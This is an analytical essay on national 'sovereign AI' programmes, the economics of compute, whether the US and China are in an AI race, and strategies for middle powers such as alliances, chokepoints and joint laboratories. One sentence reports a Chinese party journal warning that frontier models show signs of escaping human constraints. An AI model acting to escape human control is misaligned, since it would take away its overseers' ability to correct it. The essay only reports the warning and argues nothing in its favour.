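Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of a word). A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for frontier developers. GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation in 2022 or early 2023, although developers can now get better results from the same amount.

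SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for 73 days. Even at $5 an hour per chip, that would cost less than $14 million. The programme's whole budget of about $380 million is 2 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. That budget is enough for the kind of work MiniMax and Z.ai do, which is some way behind the frontier.

Other countries have less ambitious goals. By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. According to CNAS, all of these projects are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of their models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. The rest of the model projects mostly adapt an open-weight model to local languages and laws. Of the 25 projects with a known base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta.

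These models can still be useful without being the best in the world. The Swiss canton of Ticino wanted to translate confidential documents without sending them abroad, so it adapted Apertus, a model that Swiss researchers had trained from scratch. The adapted model translated the documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories come closest to the equipment that frontier research needs. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. But even five would have only about 500,000 chips in total, shared among many companies and universities. Of the sums in the table, only the target for the EU's sovereignty package, about €42 billion a year, is on the scale of a frontier developer's spending. But that money isn't secured, and is meant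 to cover semiconductors, data centres, cloud services and software as well as AI. If joining the AI race means trying to reach the frontier, hardly any state outside the United States and China has joined.

### Defence and dual-use AI

Countries that have given up on frontier AI may still want AI for their armed forces. Bego (2026), in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, finds that investment in defence technology is growing fast. Defence technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Total private investment in defence passed $48 billion in 2025, led by large deals for AI and drone companies.

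In the EU, venture investment in dual-use (civilian and military) AI rose by about 80 per cent in 2025. Some of Europe's most valuable young technology companies, such as Helsing in Germany and Tekever in Portugal, now work mainly on military AI. But Europe started from a low base, and American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all the European NATO countries combined.

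EU governments spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent ten years earlier. If they put 5 per cent of that into AI, that would be €19 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI spent on research. They are unlikely to spend it on training a frontier model, because armies mostly want drones, sensors and targeting software. Britain's 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for a digital network to find and strike targets, twice the size of the country's Sovereign AI fund.

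Bego argues that military orders could help smaller countries build an AI industry anyway. Silicon Valley grew partly on Cold War contracts, and a defence ministry can give a young company the steady income that European investors often don't. Engineers then gather around these companies and take their skills to civilian ones. Israel and Ukraine have both used their experience of war to develop technology that other countries buy, and South Korea has become a major arms exporter.

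These examples are evidence that a country can become very good at drones or cybersecurity, but weaker evidence that it can catch up in frontier AI. Israel has a great deal of talent and military demand, and came seventh in one ranking of national AI industries, but it still has no frontier developer.

Bego also expected that a fall in the value of AI companies might shift attention from frontier models to cheaper open ones, which would help smaller countries. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 suggests that investors are still willing to fund frontier AI development.

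### Security, domestic politics or prestige?

Fear of other states is only one possible reason for these programmes. The political scientist Scott Sagan set out three explanations for nuclear programmes in his 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*:

- **Security.** A state builds the bomb because it faces a threat that it can't otherwise deter. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, and China then responded to both.
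- **Domestic politics.** The bomb helps people inside the state, such as scientists who want budgets or politicians who want votes. Sagan thought this explained India's 1974 test better than any foreign threat did.
- **Prestige.** The bomb is a symbol of a modern and important country. Sagan's main example was France under de Gaulle.

Sagan warned against relying on what leaders say, because nearly all of them describe their decisions as necessary for national security. Chatham House finds that national security is "a pressing reason" for most countries to invest in domestic AI, which may well be true of the reasons governments give. Spending is a better test of their motives. A government that fears being cut off by a foreign supplier is likely to pay for things that would keep working without that supplier. One that cares about domestic politics is likely to spread the money among regions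 and well-connected companies, and one that wants prestige is likely to set its targets in terms of rankings and records.

All three explanations fit part of South Korea's effort. SK Telecom's technical report describes A.X K1 as a way to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models", which is a security reason. The government also wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers, which is about prestige. The money and chips go to large Korean companies and their partners, as one would expect from an industrial policy.

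The contest's rules help to separate these motives. In January 2026 the government eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because its model contained a component from Alibaba. A country that only wanted insurance against being cut off could have accepted that component, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. Requiring an entirely Korean model fits prestige and industrial policy better. Security is also a possible reason, because a foreign component could hide a flaw and engineers learn more by training the whole model. But SK Telecom trained its model on American chips, so the US government could still make the next one much harder to build.

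Fear of being cut off by Washington explains even less about why Abu Dhabi has joined the race. Officials there want to keep government data inside the emirate, but the cloud that holds it runs on Nvidia chips and is operated by Oracle, an American company. A government that mainly feared Washington would have chosen differently. Abu Dhabi also seeks prestige, aiming to become the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, and the Emirates have wanted income from outside oil for decades. They may also hope that hosting American data centres gives the United States another reason to defend them. That would be a security motive, but acting on it makes the country more dependent on the United States.

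Europe's official reason for joining is the risk of being cut off from foreign technology. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said when she introduced the June package that Europe can't depend on others for technology that keeps its hospitals and power grids running. But the spending looks more like ordinary European politics. The EU has spread its AI factories, which are smaller computing centres with support for local companies, over 19 sites in 16 countries. One of them, in Galicia in north-western Spain, has a budget of $97 million and will work on human, animal and environmental health with three local universities and the regional government. The project may be sensible, but a government seriously worried about losing American AI would probably concentrate its computing chips in fewer places.

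Security is therefore part of the reason in each case but not clearly the main one. It seems to matter most for the countries that train models from scratch. CNAS reports that they do so because they worry about losing foreign suppliers, although it is hard to know how much this is their real reason. Prestige may be a more common motive than officials admit. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) observes that people increasingly treat AI capacity as a measure of a country's standing. A government can gain some prestige by publishing a national AI strategy without spending much on it, and of the more than 60 countries that have published one, only a handful have dedicated money to compute.

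### How much do the programmes pay American companies?

If sovereign AI strengthens the leaders, it does so most obviously through sales. About half of the projects in the CNAS index have an American partner, and Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the data-centre projects. Nvidia reports the growth and sometimes the size of its "sovereign" sales, which allows a rough estimate of their importance.

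In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's sovereign sales were about $30 billion of the $215.9 billion total that NVIDIA (2026) announced. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that sovereign sales from May to July 2026 were more than three times those of a year earlier, while total sales roughly doubled, so the sovereign share must have risen by about half. Nvidia didn't publish the share for the same quarter a year earlier, but if it was between 10 and 14 per cent, the new share is between 15 and 20 per cent.

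| Period | Nvidia's total sales | Sovereign sales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | about $30 billion | 14% |
| May to July 2026 | $96 billion | $14–20 billion, estimated | 15–20% |

The estimate overstates what governments buy. Nvidia makes most of its sovereign sales through regional "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, often to American customers. Nscale, a British neocloud, agreed in October 2025 to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 Nvidia chips at sites in Norway, Britain, Portugal and Texas. Nvidia also supports some of this demand by guaranteeing neoclouds a minimum income from part of a data centre, in return for a share of what they earn above that minimum.

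More importantly, Nvidia could have sold most of these chips to someone else. In August it told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling in its next financial year, but that a supply shortage would limit growth to about 70 per cent. In November it raised its growth forecast to 75 per cent (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

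Suppose Nvidia's sales this year are 100, customers want 200 next year, and Nvidia can supply 175. If sovereign customers account for 15 to 20 per cent of demand, they want 30 to 40 and everyone else wants 160 to 170. Without sovereign customers, Nvidia would sell 160 to 170 instead of 175, so it would lose only 3 to 9 per cent of its sales.

The calculation relies on Nvidia's account of demand, which the company has an interest in exaggerating. It also assumes that the shortage will last. If the unsold servers that The Information reported in early December are the start of a surplus, sovereign orders would add their full 15 to 20 per cent, and they would matter most when American customers were cutting back.

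### Does the money reach the frontier developers?

Nvidia makes chips and isn't one of the leading frontier developers, so its sales strengthen OpenAI or Anthropic only if some of the profit reaches them. Some of it does, since Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI companies and guarantees some of their computing costs. At its average gross margin of 71 per cent, $30 billion of sovereign sales would leave about $21 billion before other costs. But Nvidia would probably have made the same investments without that money. Nvidia reports that it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter, so it wasn't short of cash.

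Gulf states and Singapore help the leaders more directly by investing in them. Singapore's state fund GIC was one of the two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, also helped lead the round. In the same month, Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI. Developers can spend this money on more compute, whereas a state that buys chips during a shortage leaves fewer for other buyers. These investors presumably want a good return above all, and would invest even if nobody feared an AI race.

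Sovereign programmes may also hold the frontier developers back. Chips that go to South Korea or Saudi Arabia aren't available to those developers, and extra buyers keep prices up. The effect can't be very large so far. The United States still received 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia expects the five biggest cloud companies to invest nearly $800 billion this year. At last summer's rate, sovereign sales would come to $56 billion to $80 billion a year, and American companies will rent some of that compute.

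### New suppliers and American controls

Some programmes could eventually take business from American companies. The share of projects in the CNAS index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026. SK Telecom's consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips, and Britain's purchase guarantee is meant to create similar companies. Such firms are still tiny compared with Nvidia. Rapidus, the Japanese chipmaker, would compete with TSMC in Taiwan rather than with American chip designers, who might well become its customers.

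China could gain sooner, at least in AI models. Hardly any national projects used a Chinese model before 2025, but by mid-2026 projects in six countries did. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's national model. Alibaba earns little or nothing when a government downloads Qwen, though it may gain cloud customers and developers who know its software. So a country that builds a national model to depend less on the United States may slightly strengthen China.

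Selling chips also gives Washington something to withhold. CNAS argues that a country that replaces an American cloud service with its own data centre still depends on American technology, only at a different layer. This slightly overstates the case, because chips already installed in Korea keep working after exports stop, while access to Claude can end in 90 minutes. But chips age quickly, and a country that has built its hospitals' and ministries' systems around Nvidia will need new chips every few years.

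In the last step of the claimed loop, the leaders tighten their controls when other states join. The United States came close to this in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule to cap sales of advanced chips to most countries, including Switzerland, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. The administration wanted to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and a small group of close allies, and to stop chips from reaching China. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

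Since then the United States has mostly treated sovereign AI as a market. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, software and models. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let Humain and the Emirati company G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips. Washington has also formed Pax Silica, an alliance with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and others to secure the chip supply chain, and India joined in February 2026, as Nolan reports.

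The November 2026 rule on data centres tightened controls on countries such as Malaysia and Brazil because data centres there might serve Chinese customers. If Caffarra is right about the European package, Washington's main objection to a sovereign programme so far has been that it might reduce purchases from American companies.

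## Is there really a race, or mainly talk of one?

If Washington treats other countries' AI programmes mainly as a market, it may not be in much of a race with those countries. Some researchers doubt that even the United States and China are racing, and Babic and Wong (2026) call the phrase "AI race" a misnomer.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. *Against racing to AGI* uses a strict one, under which a state is racing only if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from a wish to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state would avoid anything that slowed its own developers and would try to slow its rivals. The race must also have a finish line, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take to be an advantage big enough to dominate the world. Under a looser definition, states are racing if they speed up AI development because they expect their rivals to do so. Critics who doubt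 that there is a race have a much better case under the strict definition.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there isn't really a race. He points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that nearly everyone who describes a contest for lasting world dominance through AI is in the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Matthew Rendall and his co-authors largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor any clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

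China's published plans support this view. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its goals are to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and help China cope with its demographic problems. The five-year plan from March 2026 includes only a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China has only about a tenth of the world's compute, so a serious state AGI project would probably require the government to pool the country's computing power, and it hasn't done so.

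Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Z.ai has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu have together committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027. That is about a tenth of what Nvidia expects the five biggest cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone.

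This gap doesn't prove a lack of ambition, because export controls limit how many good chips Chinese companies can buy. Beijing's decision to hold up most of the H200s that Washington offered is better evidence of a lack of ambition, because a government that expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world would presumably have taken every chip it could get.

However, Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, and calling AI a "strategic technology" in April 2025. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Amadori and colleagues add that China has reportedly warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, for fear they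 might reveal secrets or be detained. These examples show that Americans didn't invent the rivalry, although none of them is about superintelligence and most governments want to lead in important technologies.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. A government with that fear has a reason to hold back, but also a reason to take superintelligence seriously. That would weaken the critics' case, which rests partly on the idea that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity. One essay isn't government policy,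 so it is too early to tell how Beijing will act.

### What does the American government want?

American officials often talk about a race. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. President Trump's foreword, quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In September 2026, while playing down calls for an AI slowdown, Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

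It's less clear what winning means. Under President Biden, several senior officials worried that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner a lasting advantage, so they used chip controls to slow China down. Transformer describes a different aim under Trump. David Sacks, then the White House AI chief, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a market share goal. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

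In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, but private companies still do the frontier research. Trump also agreed to sell China the H200 chip, which Rendall and his co-authors take as a sign that the United States isn't racing consistently. They see further evidence in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which led the company, one of the country's best developers, to switch off its two newest models over a security worry. A government that cared above all about reaching AGI first would hardly have done either. But the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies shows that Washington still wants to slow China down.

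### One race or two?

Johannes Späth, of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, thinks the United States and China really are racing. He argues that AI is "first-past-the-post" for them, because the country in second place falls further behind. Other states are in a different contest, over the terms on which they depend on foreign suppliers. They don't need their own frontier models, since open-weight ones are good enough for most of what they want AI for, such as logistics, targeting and public services. By his account, open-weight models catch up with closed ones within three to six months.

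The two halves of this argument don't fit together well. If open-weight models can catch up within months, so can China, and China loses little by coming second. Späth says the disadvantage compounds over time, but that depends on whether a lead in AI grows by itself, which nobody has established.

The economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that the race metaphor comes from confusing companies with countries. The leading AI companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, she writes, but countries can all gain from a technology like electricity. She thinks the metaphor harms middle powers by making their AI policy look like a choice between the United States and China. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so in her view governments should work out which foreign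 parts and services they rely on.

This is sensible advice, but Späth exaggerates how many governments need it. He says most states are playing the wrong game by competing for a frontier they can't reach. Their spending shows little sign of that, since most new sovereign AI projects are data centres and few countries apart from South Korea aim close to the frontier. Many politicians outside the two leading countries talk about a race, but they mostly don't budget for one.

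### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the US government on the AI Action Plan, and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

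Transformer took these examples largely from *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study of technology companies as "power brokers". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the study with three others, including the article's writer and Transformer's editor, so the article isn't independent support for his views.

The same talk can bring in public money. The article repeats a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

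Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. The sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, if rules slow developers down a lot, and if moving faster makes the country safer. He disputes all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. A small gap in test scores can correspond to a larger gap in time, but a lag of about eight months is still short.

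How much a government rule would reduce the American lead over China depends largely on what the rule delays. Suppose the government reviews every new American model for 30 days before its release. If the developer keeps working on its next model in the meantime, each release comes 30 days late, but the delays don't add up. An eight-month lead in released models shrinks to seven months and stays there. It might shrink by less, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new American models to distil. A rule that slowed the research itself would reduce the lead more, since its effect would grow every year.

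Talk of a race has not always prevented AI regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state passed a narrower law for frontier developers, SB 53, the following year. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said would stop China from winning, but the ban never became law. Beijing may also have weighed regulation against competitiveness in 2023, when it dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and strict content rules.

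Americans also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China doesn't get ahead, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Race talk is therefore a poor guide to what the government will do. But a warning can be true even if companies gain from it. Nvidia, for example, would gain from selling chips to China whether or not there was a race.

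### Does it matter what the leaders intend?

Even if neither the American nor the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, other states have to respond to what the two countries' AI can do. American developers may be racing mainly against each other, as Ó hÉigeartaigh says, but their models can find security holes in anyone's software, and the American armed forces reportedly used one in the war on Iran. The Chinese defence ministry has to plan for those abilities whatever Anthropic's or OpenAI's motives are. A purely commercial contest can therefore create a security dilemma. This is the best reply to the critics, because their evidence is about what governments want rather than what AI can do.

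Stated aims are weak evidence of whether states are racing. In 1947 Britain secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, so published plans would not have revealed the decision. Abiri notes that policy debates in Beijing are so opaque that outsiders have to infer intentions from speeches and changes in the rules. American statements aren't much more reliable, since Trump has promised global dominance while selling China advanced chips.

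China would have trouble hiding a very large AGI project, though. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had almost as much compute as all of China. A secret project on OpenAI's scale would have taken most of the chips that Chinese companies were using, and their customers would have noticed. A smaller project could have stayed hidden.

Finally, people who believe in a race can start one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge collection of essays worry more about this than about whether the race framing is accurate. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls push China to seek leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan. The American plan may also have weakened advocates of more caution in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese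 participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. That is only one person's account. A clearer example of belief driving a race comes from the Cold War, when the United States built up its missile force in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall's group both accept that talk of a race could create one, and this is the main reason they want Americans to stop talking about it. But it also means they can't rule out a race now by showing that there was none in 2017, when Americans began to worry about one. Since 2022 the United States has restricted chip sales to China, and China has put more effort into making its own chips.

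### How to tell a security race from industrial competition

Governments subsidise chips, data centres and research whether or not they are in a race, so neither the money nor the speeches can settle the question. Decisions where security conflicts with profit are more useful evidence. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes military from economic competition. A country preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems even from third countries, while one that wanted economic victory would treat AI more like oil than like nuclear weapons.

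| What one would expect in a security race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses profitable sales that help its rival | Partly: it bans sales of the best chips but allows the H200 | No: its companies let anyone download strong models |
| Takes foreign technology that would speed it up | Yes, but it would do so for profit too | No: it held up most of the H200s |
| Keeps its best work secret | Partly: companies publish little, and the government briefly cut off foreign users | Partly: it restricts some researchers' travel, but many companies publish their models |
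| Puts frontier research under state control | No | No sign of it |
| Removes rules that slow its developers | Partly: it revoked Biden's AI order but now asks to see new models before release | Partly: it dropped licensing but kept security assessments |
| Changes policy because of its rival | Yes: chip controls since 2022 | Yes: a stronger push for Chinese chips |

Neither country appears to be in an all-out race to AGI. The clearest signs of a race on the looser definition are in the last row, where the two countries respond to each other, but ordinary industrial rivals do that too. The sacrifices each government accepts are better evidence. American chip controls deprive Nvidia, the country's most important chip company, of sales that may be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. An industrial policy would normally help such a company sell more, so security must be a large part of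 the reason for the controls. China has accepted slower AI development by turning away American chips, but that could be either a security measure or ordinary protection for Huawei.

The evidence on China would change if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their models, or took over the companies' chips for a single project. The evidence on the United States would change if the government took over a frontier developer, or banned foreign use of the best models for years rather than 18 days.

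## Can states be safe without joining the race?

A government that can't build frontier AI or stop the United States and China from competing can still limit how much their AI could harm it. The table below sets out six ways to do this. None of them protects against every danger, so each government has to decide which dangers it most wants protection from.

| Option | Fear it answers best | Main cost | How it could fail |
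|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a chokepoint | Domination, being cut off | Decades of investment in one industry | The leader finds another supplier |
| Guaranteed access through an alliance | Attack, being cut off | Following the leader's policy on China | The leader breaks its promise |
| Relying on open-weight models | Being cut off | Chips and staff to run them | Developers stop publishing them |
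| A joint laboratory | Being cut off | More than $10 billion a year | Its members quarrel or it falls behind |
| Adopting AI faster than others | Economic domination | Reform of public services | Dependence on foreign models grows |
| Agreed limits on the most advanced AI | Attack, domination | Waiting longer for AI's benefits | A state cheats |

### Chokepoints

If Washington cut off the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan from frontier models, that country could threaten to withhold the machines, chips or materials it supplies. Withholding them would hurt the supplier too, and would take effect slowly. TSMC could keep making chips for a long time without new lithography machines, unless ASML also stopped servicing the old ones. By contrast, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to shut foreigners out in June 2026. Controlling a chokepoint therefore protects a country better against a long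 cut-off than a short one.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that although Europe has ASML, it weakens its own bargaining power by not having a common semiconductor policy.

Countries without a chip industry could look for a chokepoint elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests finding a sector that AI progress must pass through to affect the real world. If AI designs thousands of new drugs, for example, developers will need hospitals that can test them. But many countries have good hospitals, so drug testing would be much harder to monopolise than EUV lithography.

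### Pax Silica and the June cut-off

Joining an alliance is easier than controlling a chokepoint, but it depends on the leading country keeping its word. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel joined the United States in signing the Pax Silica Declaration on supply chains in December 2025, according to the American think tank ITIF. India signed on 20 February 2026, as Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, including those from these countries.

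The EU was not yet a member of Pax Silica. Its cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June (European Commission, 2026, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*).

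India raised the cut-off at a Pax Silica summit in Washington that week. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, quotes the head of the Indian delegation, S. Krishnan, as saying American officials gave an assurance that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". This is India's account of the conversation, and the wording would still let Washington withhold a new model from the start, as it reportedly did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day after Krishnan spoke, the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, but no foreign ones.

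However, the declaration covers supply chains and did not promise anyone access to models. Membership grew to 25 by August, and 35 countries signed a separate statement about expanding access to AI. Countries give up little by signing, so this growth is weak evidence that the new members trust Washington.

Forethought suggests a bigger bargain, in which allies demand continued access to frontier AI and military technology in return for the help the United States needs to beat China. Forethought admits that guaranteeing this access is the hard part. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, argues that no such guarantee can hold, because American systems remain under American law wherever they run. That goes a bit too far, since a guarantee can discourage a cut-off even if it can't prevent one. Allies could, for example, make deliveries of chipmaking machines conditional on access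 to models.

### Using AI instead of developing it

A country could also leave frontier development to others and concentrate on using their models well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that gets more out of each model could keep up economically without developing its own. It would have to change how its public services work. It would also have to support its citizens if income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI.

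Adopting foreign models makes a cut-off more dangerous, because a country whose hospitals and tax offices depend on them has more to lose. *The Race Worth Winning* leaves open what contracts, technology or institutions could guarantee permanent access.

Open-weight models are the obvious backup. Caudron compares the most powerful models to a Ferrari in city traffic and argues that weaker ones can do the everyday work of companies and governments. That is plausible for translating documents or answering letters, but less so for cyber-defence, given how far behind the open-weight Kimi K3 was in July's test of cyberattack ability. A government could run routine services on open-weight models on its own machines and pay for frontier models only where they make a real difference. It would need enough chips and trained staff to move everything to open-weight models in an emergency.

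This plan depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. Many of the best are Chinese, so the Chinese government could stop their release. Copies other governments had already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind the newest models every month.

Caudron also dismisses the fear of domination as nonsense, arguing that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order. The war on Iran and the June cut-off suggest that a superpower can at least use AI, or withhold it, on a smaller scale.

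### What would a joint laboratory cost?

Suppose Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands set up a laboratory with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The chips and servers would cost about $34 billion, at a rough price for recent Nvidia systems of $20,000 per H100-equivalent. The other figures in this budget are round assumptions.

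| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers: $34 billion over four years | $8.5 billion |
| Buildings, power supply and cooling: $15 billion over 15 years | $1 billion |
| Electricity | $1 billion |
| Researchers, data and other costs | $3 billion |
| Total | $13.5 billion |

That total is about 0.06 per cent of the seven countries' combined GDP, and less than the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Germany would pay about $3 billion a year if each country contributed in proportion to its economy.

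But the laboratory would be out of date when it opened. If it started work at the beginning of 2029, and OpenAI's compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since the end of 2025, OpenAI would have 36 times as much compute as the laboratory. If better methods also kept cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the laboratory would be about 19 months behind. Today's open-weight models are only about four months behind, so the laboratory would do better to start from one of those than to repeat the work.

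To stay near the frontier, the seven countries would need to spend closer to OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026, and more in later years. Belfield (2024) projects in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The cheaper laboratory makes more sense as insurance in case developers stop publishing open-weight models.

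Sharing the AI laboratory or getting chips for it may be harder than paying for it. European countries have shared the physics laboratory CERN for seven decades, but CERN costs roughly a tenth as much and has no military secrets or customers to argue over. The AI laboratory would also need about 700,000 Nvidia chips, and the US government could block the sale. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments might have to use their control over parts of the chip supply chain as leverage to get them.

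Belfield instead proposes an American-led project with allies, and argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single country or by big technology companies. It would solve the problem of getting chips. But the United States could later push its partners out, as it did with Britain after the two countries built the atomic bomb together.

### Carnegie's four worlds

Which option is worth paying for depends on how AI develops. In their October 2026 article for Carnegie, Winter-Levy and two colleagues sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. They describe a future with fast progress and a large gap as Chokepoint World. The names of the other three worlds suggest where they belong and which strategies suit them:

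| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | **Transform or Die:** adopt AI quickly, using open-weight models | **Chokepoint World:** hold something the United States needs |
| Slow progress | **Adopt for Advantage:** adopt AI well and switch freely between suppliers | **Tiered Access:** use an alliance to get into the top tier |

In Chokepoint World, the leading developers have found ways to stop distillation and protect their methods, and American export controls still work. The gap between American and Chinese models grows fast. Security agencies push to restrict the strongest models, and even allies may get access only for their government agencies.

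The present looks closest to Transform or Die, since progress is fast and good open-weight models follow the leading models within months. But if progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in ability, which could lead to Chokepoint World even if followers copy as quickly as they do now.

Winter-Levy and colleagues consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. They give the example of Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Taiwan's success also shows how long a chokepoint takes to build, and most countries have no obvious candidate for one. For them, adoption backed by open-weight models is probably the most reliable strategy. It brings some benefit in all four worlds, although in the two with a large gap it could leave a country with second-rate defences. A joint laboratory seems most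 useful in Tiered Access, where having a good model of its own is valuable to a country and the frontier moves slowly enough to catch up with.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests four approaches without tying them to a forecast in this way: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Aligning with the US could conflict with hedging, because Washington designed Pax Silica to build supply chains without China. So far, Washington has tolerated countries doing some of both. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but a national project there uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

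Brookings puts more weight on cooperation and argues that middle powers can collectively preserve "meaningful technological agency". Both papers are about managing dependence on the United States and China rather than ending it. Cooperation could have helped in June. India raised the cut-off on the sidelines of a summit, but Washington would have found it harder to dismiss a joint demand from the countries that supply its chip industry.

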